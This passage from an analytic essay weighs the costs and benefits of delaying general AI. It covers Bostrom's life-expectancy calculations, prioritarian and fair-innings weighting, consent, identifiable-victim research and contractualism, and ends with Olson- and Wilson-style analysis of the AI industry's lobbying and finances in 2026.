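|---|---|---|
| 60 | 126 years | 26 years |
| 70 | 11 years | 7 years |
| 80 | 2 years | 2 years |

(In the middle column, the number is *xe* ÷ (1 − *x* − *s*), where *e* is the number of years the person would ordinarily have left. At 60, that is 0.1 × 23.6 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8813).)

A 60-year-old is past the cut-off age, so she loses on the first measure. But if the policy removes the whole risk, she gains from it unless general AI would add more than a century to her life. The cut-off ages therefore matter most to people who expect general AI to bring very long lives. An 80-year-old, however, loses from the delay even if general AI would add only three years to her life.

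Narrow tools make the delay less harmful by keeping more people alive until general AI arrives. If specialised medicine lowered American death rates by a quarter throughout the ten years, the cut-off would rise from about 57 to about 61. Narrow tools would also leave fewer years for general AI to add. Most of the South Sudanese babies don't need AI of any kind to survive. In Japan, only about 2 babies in 1,000 die before age five.

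People also care about their families. Suppose again that the policy removes the whole 10% risk. For an American of 70, the chance of living to see general AI falls from 90% to 76%. For her 10-year-old grandchild, it rises from 90% to almost 100%. If she has three grandchildren of that age and cares about each of them half as much as she does about herself, their gains just outweigh her loss. Old and young care about each other, but Bostrom thinks this may slightly favour waiting if the old count for more because they are worse off, since the people they care about are mostly younger than they are.

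### Priority for the worse off

An analyst who adds up these gains and losses has to decide how much each person counts. Suppose the policy halves a 10% risk. A 70-year-old American's chance of living to see general AI falls by 18 percentage points, and a 30-year-old's rises by about 3.5, so five or six 30-year-olds together gain as much as one 70-year-old loses. If the 70-year-old counts double because she is worse off, it takes ten or eleven 30-year-olds to balance her loss.

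Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, favours an earlier AI launch. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and people who are old or sick have less time to wait for a safer one.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich ones, because their shorter lives outweigh their younger age. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The average number of remaining years among people now alive differs much less, but it is still higher in rich countries.

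The argument is weakest on whether the cures would reach the people it is meant to help. A catastrophe would hit Malawi on the same day as California, but a new treatment might take decades to reach Malawi. By the calculation used for the 60-year-old American, a delay that removed the whole risk would make a 50-year-old Malawian man lose years only if general AI would have added more than about 90 years to his life. If he has only a 30% chance of ever receiving the treatment, it would have to add 300 years. Higher living standards could still give him a reason to want general AI soon, but they would have to reach him too. So giving priority to the poor favours speed only if the benefits are very large or spread quickly.

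### Four ways of counting age

Someone's age may itself make them better or worse off than other people. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it.

| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | The old | Earlier | Leaves it open |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls it later | Mistaken |
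| A longer total lifespan | Mostly the old in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries | More plausible than counting years already lived |
| A full life of about 70 years, with little value in living longer | The young | Much later | Rejects it |

Bostrom argues against counting years already lived by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 without a therapy, but there is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because the child has lived for less time. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has less time left. Counting total lifespans makes their claims equal, since both would otherwise live for 30 years.

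Bostrom's conclusion about total lifespans depends on his forecast that decades of medical progress will give most young people in rich countries longer lives than today's 80-year-olds. At 2024 death rates, today's 80-year-olds would have the longer lives. The tables in Arias and colleagues imply a total lifespan of 79.0 years for an American newborn, 81.0 for a 40-year-old and 89.4 for an 80-year-old, whose figure is higher because it excludes people who died younger. If death rates fall by 0.73% a year, the US government's central assumption, the newborn's total rises only to the mid-eighties. Medicine would have to improve faster than that for a comparison of total lifespans to give the old more weight than the young.

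The fourth way, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", treats a person as a cup that about 70 years of life will fill. The old then have little to lose from a bad launch and less to gain from a good one, while the young might never reach 70. Bostrom thinks people find this attractive because old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

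That is good evidence that the very old value their lives, but it also suggests that many would be reluctant to risk the time they have left. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health would presumably refuse a risk of immediate death above about 8% for the same reward. These patients might accept a larger risk if general AI could also give them many extra years, but nobody asked them about that.

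### Fair innings

The "fair innings" view in health ethics, which the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams discussed, also gives priority to people who have not reached a normal lifespan, on grounds of fairness. On this view, someone who would die at 30 without treatment would miss years that most people get, and so has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than someone who has already had those years, even if life after 70 is just as valuable to the person living it.

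Bostrom notes this difference in a footnote but does not answer the fair innings view in his main argument. An 85-year-old who loves life has still had far more of it than a 30-year-old. On the fair innings view, an 85-year-old's death during the delay would count for less than a 20-year-old's death in a catastrophe.

The same principle strengthens the claims of people in poor countries who would die in middle age during the delay. At 2024 death rates, 78% of Americans would live to 70. At Malawi's 2018 rates, about 64% of women and 53% of men would. An analyst who used fair innings to discount the claims of elderly Americans would have to give extra weight to those of a 50-year-old in Malawi, who might also want general AI soon.

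General AI could also change what counts as a normal lifespan. As Bostrom points out, if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to match. Everyone who died at 85 just before the change would have had a short life by the new standard. The fair innings view weakens the claims of the old only if we compare them with people who lived before them or alongside them. That comparison seems more natural while nobody knows whether such long lives are possible, but it would be harder to defend to an 85-year-old if a life-extending treatment were a year away.

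### Killing 97% of people to give 3% very long lives

Bostrom's now-or-never rule favours a launch at any risk below about 97%. In a footnote, he adds that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics have used this footnote to argue that if the rule favours a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, it also favours one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find such a launch horrifying, but the rule favours it because the average would be 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they can expect now.

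The critics add that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations. If 97% of people died, about 250 million would survive and could have children, whereas the gamble would probably leave no survivors.

Bostrom replied that the rule only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy and does not make the risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to continue. Some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone started with the same chance, and they would object to giving 3% of people enormous lives and the rest none.

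The first reply is fair, but his later timing models have the same problem. The basic model favours launching once the risk has fallen from 50% to just under 19%. It would give the same score to a launch certain to kill 19% of people, or about 1.5 billion. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die helps a legislature that declines to ban general AI more than it helps the company that launches it. A gamble that kills everyone treats people equally, but that is a poor reason to prefer it to an outcome with survivors.

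Bostrom's arithmetic still holds, but the objection shows that a higher average life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch, because people also have claims against being killed for other people's benefit. They might waive such a claim, but someone would have to ask them first.

### Who has to agree

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to lift, though the driver, unlike the company head, asks his passengers first. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

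Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, since a single refusal could stop any large project. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population". He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

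One vote might not be enough, because small risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. At 2% per release, the chance that humanity survives 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

But people who would die because of a delay have not agreed to it either. A patient with a fatal lung disease might reasonably say that a ten-year ban risks his life without his permission, yet Häggström demands consent only for building the technology. One defence of this difference is that a launch exposes people to a new danger, while a ban leaves them with the illness they already have. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation but cannot insist that somebody invent one. The lung patient can accept the risk of general AI for himself but not for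 his neighbours, and no company can launch it only for volunteers.

This defence works better for a company that chooses to wait than for a law that makes every company wait. A ban stops willing developers from helping willing patients, which is more like holding back a rescuer than declining to attempt a rescue. A law that withdrew today's assistants would also take away help that people already have. Giving everyone a veto over both launches and bans wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody would surely veto each, and the outcome would depend on whether the launch or the ban counted as doing nothing.

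The demand for consent should therefore apply to both decisions, although the people whom a launch would endanger have an additional complaint if nobody asks them. In practice, consent would have to mean a vote, and the old and the sick would probably lose it if people voted only for their own survival. The world's median age is a little over 30. If a ten-year delay would cut a risk from 10% to 4%, it would improve the chances of living to see general AI for all the 30-year-olds in the first table, including the Malawian men, but reduce them for most people over 60.

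They might lose the next vote as well. Bostrom warns that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait. By the time the chosen date arrives, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but an effective worldwide ban would remove that competition. Consent to a ten-year delay should therefore last only ten years. A second vote could go the same way, but voters would have to decide again with newer evidence about the risk. Some of those who were 50 at the first vote would also have much less time left.

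## Judging the claims of known patients and unknown catastrophe victims

Many people feel that someone who is dying now has a stronger claim to help than someone who might die in a future disaster. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes the best-known description of this feeling, which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, people will flood the post office with coins for her. But if they read that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will get worse and slightly more patients will die, few will "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

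The girl is an identified victim, a particular person known to be at high risk. The hospital patients are statistical victims, because we can expect some of them to die but cannot say which. In 1987 an 18-month-old American, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well, and strangers gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that the same effort put into preventive care could have saved hundreds of children.

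### What the experiments found

Identified victims differ from statistical ones in several ways, and Jenni and Loewenstein tested four that might explain the difference in sympathy. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to act in pairs of situations. The last column leaves out people who gave both situations the same rating. They were the majority in every row except the third.

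| Possible cause | Situations | Who rated which higher |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured person, or an injured young secretary on her way to see her parents | Person 13, secretary 8 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt, or about ten likely deaths from an allergy to it | Certain 26, likely 6 |
| Share of the group at risk | All 25 yearly deaths at one road junction, or 25 of the 50,000 on all US roads | Junction 44, all roads 13 |
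| Timing | Someone already exposed to a deadly pesticide, or someone about to be | Already exposed 12, about to be 24 |

Another 41 people saw each pair side by side. The preference for preventing certain deaths almost vanished (11 to 8), but they still preferred the junction by 21 to 3. In a second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, only the effect of the group's size reappeared, and it was weak. People gave a pedestrian bridge higher priority when they read that the two people it was expected to save were among 4 killed at that crossing than when they were among 1,700 killed across Pennsylvania. A trapped man's life story and photograph did not reliably increase support for rescuing him.

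Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the whole identifiable victim effect might come from the share of a group that people can save. They also thought this share was a poor basis for policy, because anyone can redraw the group. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population is no worse than one that kills a tenth of everyone. In a debate about AI, supporters of a ban could say that a catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people out of 8.2 billion. An AI company could count only the patients with one curable disease and leave out the many more AI could not help.

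Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effect exists. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people cared more about a victim who had already been selected, even if they learned nothing about that person. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught people about the tendency to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones before asking for donations. People then gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so explaining the bias reduced giving overall.

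But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the 2007 work in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and did not find the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, puts the effect's estimated size at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* and, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate.

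An online appeal is a poor substitute for a real emergency like a child trapped in a well, so these failures don't show that real cases don't move people. But they make it risky to assume that the public will side with patients against a policy that delays general AI.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story about an AI danger, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, and those about one victim raised it slightly more.

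The write-up describes the stories about individuals as more vivid in its text but less vivid in a chart caption. The caption is almost certainly wrong. In the statistical analysis, vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference in concern (0.04 of 0.06), in the direction that favours stories about individuals. That would make no sense if readers had found those stories less vivid, unless vividness somehow made them less concerned. The most compelling story was about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one set in an invented future; the others came from news reports. Catastrophe victims can therefore be presented as individuals too, if someone invents them.

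### Whether the patients are identified

Doctors know which patients are dying, but nobody knows which of them general AI would save. If 100 people in a hospital ward will die this year and AI would save five, all 100 are identified people in danger, but the five beneficiaries are statistical.

If general AI is banned, it may be impossible even in principle to say which patients it would have saved. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, separates ignorance that a better test could remove from cases where there is no fact to find. A genetic test might reveal which children a vaccine will fail to protect, but after a successful vaccination campaign, there may be no fact about who would have died without it. Patients cured by general AI would know who they are, but if it is banned, there may be no fact about whom it would have saved. That depends on which drugs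 it would have found first and who would have joined the trials, and none of that will have happened.

The victims of a catastrophe are easier to list than the patients. Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone next year, but if it did, the victims would be everyone then alive. So it is misleading to describe the choice as being between known patients and anonymous future victims.

Patients would be fully identified if they were already recovering on a treatment found by general AI when a new law cut off the supply. That gives a legislature some reason to exempt treatments already in use or in trials. Outside such cases, known patients and unknown catastrophe victims differ mainly in their odds, since a dying patient may have more to gain from early AI than a healthy person has to fear from it.

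### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism is a moral theory that takes such individual differences seriously. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right only if we could justify it to each person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that people can object only on their own behalf. They also cannot reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A million people with headaches therefore cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

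Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone acts, so a 5% risk of death counts for a twentieth as much as certain death. Ex post contractualists compare how people end up, so someone who dies has a full complaint even if the death was unlikely.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the difference between ex post and ex ante contractualism with a case in which a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. An ex ante contractualist chooses the second, as most parents probably would.

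### Five per cent against one per cent

Suppose early general AI would give each of 60 million dying patients, about as many as die each year, a 5% chance of rescue. Suppose also that a narrow-only policy would remove that chance but spare each of the world's 8.2 billion people a 1% risk of death.

An individual patient has a stronger claim than an individual potential catastrophe victim, because early AI would raise the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, while the policy would raise the potential victim's by one. But in expectation, early AI would save only 3 million patients (5% of 60 million), while the policy would save 82 million people (1% of 8.2 billion). About 600,000 of those 82 million are patients who would die anyway, but excluding them barely changes the total. Even if AI were certain to cure all 60 million patients, the policy would still save more lives.

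The two methods do not always disagree. The next table varies the risk reduction and keeps the patients' chance at 5%.

| The policy lowers everyone's risk by | Stronger single claim | Expected deaths the policy prevents, against 3 million patients | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | Patient | 820,000 | Patients |
| 1 point | Patient | 82 million | Everyone else |
| 10 points | Healthy person | 820 million | Everyone else |

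Comparing total losses favors the policy if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.04 percentage points, while comparing individual claims favors it if the reduction exceeds 5 points. Only people who expect a reduction between these figures have to decide whether the number of people affected matters. If the policy lasted ten years and each year's patients lost the same 5% chance, the lower threshold would rise to about 0.4 points, but the higher one would stay at 5.

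This comparison treats every death as an equal loss. If a rescued patient would live ten more years, a 5% chance of rescue adds half a year to their life expectancy. A 1% risk of death takes the same amount from a 30-year-old and slightly more from a 20-year-old. So the patients have the stronger individual claims only if the treatment gives them more than ten or twelve years, or if analysts count a death the same at any age. A drug that gives a patient only three more years before another disease kills them would not be enough.

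### Frick's defence of comparing prospects

The philosopher Johann Frick is the main defender of the ex ante form and sets out the case for it in *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). As Rüger reconstructs the argument, it begins with one of the children, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 on average and the paralysing one 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the risky one. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, so whatever happens, we can tell every child that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

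Frick then considers cases where people's interests conflict. In one, a miner, Jones, will die unless others pay for a costly rescue. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones. If only one other miner faced the 3% risk, Jones would obviously come first, and adding 99 others does not strengthen that miner's claim. By the same reasoning, a healthy person who faces a 1% risk from AI does not gain a stronger claim because 8 billion others share the risk. A government that followed this argument alone would allow general AI for the patients' sake, unless a ban cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points.

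The problem with this argument is that it sets no limit on how many people may be lost. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a lottery that will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 risk, so comparing individuals' prospects favours saving Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

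Frick accepts that the view goes too far. If 1,000 other miners were at risk and 20 of them would die on average, the loss of life might be a good enough reason to leave Jones. He therefore treats contractualism as only one part of morality, alongside people's overall well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and Francis replies that if the extra reasons give the right answer whenever numbers matter, contractualism seems to add nothing. In the AI example, the policy saves about 27 people for every patient who dies as a result. Frick sets no exact limit and allows that it could be above or below 20 lives to one, so his view does not settle whether 27 to one is enough.

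### When a blood test changes the answer

The result of comparing prospects also depends heavily on what people happen to know. Suppose a new blood test showed which 3 million of the 60 million patients general AI would certainly cure, and that it could do nothing for the rest. General AI would still save 3 million lives, but the strongest single claim would rise from a 5% chance of a cure to 100%. A ban that lowered everyone's risk by 20 percentage points would pass the ex ante test before the blood test was available and fail it afterward. Supporters of the ban would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from developing the blood test.

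Żuradzki raises this problem about vaccines. On Frick's account, whether officials may use a vaccine that will fail certain children can depend on whether the test that identifies those children is cheap. Żuradzki doubts that a public official should favour people because of such information, particularly if it is only a name or an identity number.

Rüger makes the objection more vivid with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving each hostage there with a lasting but fairly minor injury. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. But when the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the weak box (9.62 on the ten-point scale, against 9.52). So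 an ex ante contractualist must let the person in the weak box die, merely because nobody can see who it is.

We could favour the dying without giving names such importance by valuing chances unequally. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, argues that an extra percentage point of survival chance matters more for someone who has almost no chance than for someone who is fairly safe. This would strengthen the case for the patients, whose chances rise from nothing to 5%. But to outweigh the 82 million, each of their points would have to count more than 27 times as much as a healthy person's. Stefánsson doesn't argue for so extreme a weighting, and adds that chances may become more valuable again when someone is very close to certain survival. This might apply to raising a healthy person's chance from 99% to 100%.

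### Comparing outcomes instead

Ex post contractualists can reach either answer about AI, depending on how they treat unlikely disasters. Scanlon's original theory set aside each person's chance of being harmed. On a strict reading, someone killed by AI and a patient who missed a cure have both lost their lives, so their complaints are equal and the larger group prevails. That favours the policy by 8.2 billion to 3 million. But it would favour the policy just as strongly if the risk were one in a billion, and the same reasoning would make it hard to justify flying aeroplanes or building bridges. Scanlon later moved to the ex ante form of contractualism.

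Many ex post theorists avoid this by discounting harms when it is unlikely that anyone will suffer them. In the AI example, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe would happen even without the policy, whereas some patients would almost certainly die for lack of a cure. So these theorists would side with the patients.

That "almost certainly" assumes that the patients' chances are largely independent, as they would be if AI cured some diseases and not others. If the 5% instead means a one-in-twenty chance that AI cures everybody, and otherwise it cures nobody, then any benefit to the patients is unlikely too. The truth is probably a mixture, since AI must first prove good at medicine in general and then succeed with each disease. It seems odd for the patients' claims to depend so heavily on whether their chances are independent, when each patient has a 5% chance either way.

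Suikkanen suggests a compromise in which people can object both to harms they suffer and to risks they have to live under. A healthy person could then complain about reckless AI development even if no disaster followed. That seems right, but dying patients could also complain about having to live without a chance of rescue, so the compromise does not settle which complaint is stronger.

### Small risks to very large numbers

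Francis examines a choice with nearly the same structure as the one about AI. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million people in New York will die, and 100 Texans are certain to die. We can remove the risk or save the Texans, but not both. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, but there is a 99.99% chance that it saves nobody. The most common ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans.

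Francis favours New York, though he accepts only partial aggregation, the view that many lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

1. In the lottery case, where 800 New Yorkers are sure to die, we should save them instead of Ted. So a 1-in-10,000 risk of death must be serious enough to count against a certain death.
2. A person's claim cannot become weaker because of how other people's risks are arranged. A New Yorker with a 1-in-10,000 risk faces the same danger whether 800 people will die for certain or everybody will die together in one unlikely event. So the risk must still count when it takes the form of a single catastrophe.

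Once the New Yorkers' claims count, they prevail because there are so many New Yorkers. In the AI example, each person's 1% risk would likewise count against a patient's 5% chance, and the total of 82 million would outweigh the 3 million.

Each person's prospects can be the same whether the risk comes from a disaster that probably won't happen or from a steady toll of deaths, though some readers will resist the second step because the two feel different. If everyone dies together, no one survives to rebuild, which seems to make the catastrophe worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. So for AI, doubts about the second step don't strengthen the patients' claims much.

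Francis also distinguishes whether a claim counts from whether it stops other claims from counting. A small risk of death still counts when weighed against a certain death, but it does not stop many people's lesser losses from counting. His example is driving someone with a broken finger to hospital, which is permissible even though it puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. Supporters of AI restrictions therefore cannot dismiss lost wages or lost advice just by saying that lives are at stake. If the restrictions lowered the risk by only a minute amount, enough of those losses might outweigh that reduction.

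Critics dislike that the view allows us to prevent a large enough number of migraines in Texas instead of saving one randomly chosen Californian from death. Francis replies that people already accept such trades. He roughly estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems might kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban the screens. People would probably feel differently if the factories were sure to kill several people they could name. Their acceptance may only show that they don't think about air pollution while watching a film, but the example is still a fair warning against treating every risk of death, however small, as a reason to forbid something useful.

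### Deaths nobody can predict

Statistical victims also differ in how predictable their numbers are. Forecasters can say fairly accurately how many people will die on a country's roads next year, though not who, but they cannot say whether a rare catastrophe will kill no one or billions. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* that society usually takes more care over predictable deaths, even when the expected number is the same. A summary from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gives two of their reasons: low probabilities are hard to estimate, and decision-makers can have rational incentives to neglect them.

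A minister deciding whether to limit AI to narrow systems might have an incentive to neglect the risk of catastrophe. If the limit would remove a 1% risk that everyone dies, a minister who rejects it has a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe and being able to take credit for the cures. If the catastrophe does happen, nobody will be left to hold the minister responsible. A minister who adopts the limit will face grieving families every year and can never point to anyone it saved. A minister who cared only about reputation would therefore give the risk almost no weight, although it amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

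However, the losses from delay are less predictable than they look. Roughly 60 million people will die next year, but nobody can forecast how many of them general AI would have saved. An official who demanded firm figures before acting would therefore have to set aside both the cures and the catastrophe, and consider only the effects that are easiest to count, such as jobs and company profits.

The argument of Lipsitch and colleagues is a reason to estimate the risk of catastrophe, rather than round it down to zero, and multiply it by the number of potential victims. A 0.01% risk is still less important than a 1% risk, and at 0.01% the patients in the example would have the larger total claim as well as the stronger individual claims. The argument also has less force against people who think AI is very dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five is not describing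 a rare event, and a minister who agreed would have much to fear from ignoring it.

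## Judging whether the policy could be passed and kept

A narrow-only policy could do far more good than harm and still never become law, because the people who would lose by it may be much better at defending their interests politically than the people who would gain. It could also pass in a year of public alarm and disappear a few elections later. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation of why some groups defend their interests better than others.

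### Small groups with large stakes

Olson pointed out that a law that helps a whole group also helps members who did nothing to get it passed, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. A member will pay for a campaign alone only if their own gain is larger than the campaign's whole cost. At least one of five companies with billions at stake will probably meet that condition, but nobody will in a group of millions of people who each have a few thousand dollars at stake.

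Suppose a $50 million campaign can change the chance that a narrow-only law passes by five percentage points. An AI company that would lose $500 billion under the law gains $25 billion on average by campaigning against it, or 500 times the cost. Ten million office workers, like the 56-year-old in the earlier calculation, would each be $24,000 better off under the law. A campaign for it is worth $1,200 to each of them, or $12 billion in total, and would cost them only $5 each. But one worker's $5 pays for a ten-millionth of the campaign and earns her about a hundredth of a cent, so neither she nor the others contribute.

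Large groups do organise, but Olson thought they mostly manage it through selective incentives, which are benefits that only members receive. AARP, the American association for older people, attracts tens of millions of members partly with insurance and discounts, and then lobbies on their behalf. It is hard to think of a similar benefit that would bring together everyone who wants to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe.

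### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), used Olson's argument about who organises to sort policies by the kind of conflict they produce. He asked whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many, and asked the same about its benefits.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics, as when unions and employers fight over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics, as when a government makes carmakers build safer cars |
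| Costs fall on many | Client politics, as when an import quota enriches sugar growers and makes sugar slightly dearer | Majoritarian politics, as with state pensions |

The name "entrepreneurial" refers to politicians and campaigners, not to business. Wilson thought such a law would usually fail unless someone could rouse a public that would not organise on its own, often by using a scandal or disaster.

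The groups affected by a narrow-only policy fit his scheme as follows.

| Group | Main stake | Concentrated or spread out | Power to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms and investors | Large loss | Concentrated | Very strong |
| The sick | Loss of treatment | Spread over patients whom nobody can name yet | Strong for some diseases |
| The old | Loss from a long delay | Spread out | Strong in rich countries, though so far for other purposes |
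| People in poor countries | Lost services, but lower risk | Spread out | Almost none in the countries that would decide |
| Workers | Mostly a gain in pay | Spread out, except in a few occupations | Mainly through unions, whose demands so far have been different |
| The young | Gain in safety | Spread out | Weak, since they vote less often than the old |
| Future generations | Gain in safety, if they count at all | Spread over people who do not exist | None |

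AI firms and their investors are the only group with a clearly concentrated stake, and they would lose, so the policy belongs mostly under entrepreneurial politics. The details of the law could change that. Withdrawing today's assistants would add a second group of organised losers, the software companies that have built products on them. A generous market for licensed narrow tools would create organised winners and move the policy towards interest-group politics. If licences became hard to get, the firms that already had them might come to support the law to keep rivals out, and the policy would then become client politics.

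### What the AI companies have at stake

Anthropic is the easiest company to value because it went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at that day's close at roughly $1.75 trillion, with the shares 17% above the offer price. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) puts the shares about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

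If a narrow-only policy would destroy half of that, lowering its chance of becoming law by one percentage point would be worth $11 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. That is about 140 times what all AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. (A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.) By this measure, the companies have spent surprisingly little. Political scientists have noticed the same thing about other industries. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) asks why firms give so little if donations really buy policy, and concludes that donations probably buy much less than people assume. The AI companies may also not have needed to spend more, because nobody has come close to passing a law that would halve their value.

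Anthropic's spending commitments matter as much as its valuation. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so they make sense only if the company expects to grow a great deal. Under a freeze, an AI company that had to stop improving its models would lose more than prospective gains, because it would still owe the money it had committed unless its suppliers agreed to new terms.

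The suppliers would therefore join the opposition, and their lenders might too. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes financial trouble in one place more likely to spread. Finance ministries would worry about a law that made much of this debt hard to repay, even though they have no particular attachment to AI companies.

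Officials would also worry about growth. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision of third-quarter growth to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Some of that investment would survive, since narrow systems also need data centres. But a government that passed the law would probably see construction fall within a year, well before the next election, and might never see the benefit. The losers from a narrow-only policy would therefore include more people than the shareholders of a few firms, and they would have allies inside government, which Olson's theory doesn't require.

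### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years and not only on AI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology firm. These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, or about $4,600 for every dollar it spent on lobbying.

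Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their executives and their investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The Center campaigns against this kind of spending. It describes the donors as an "incredibly small group", which is what Olson would have predicted.

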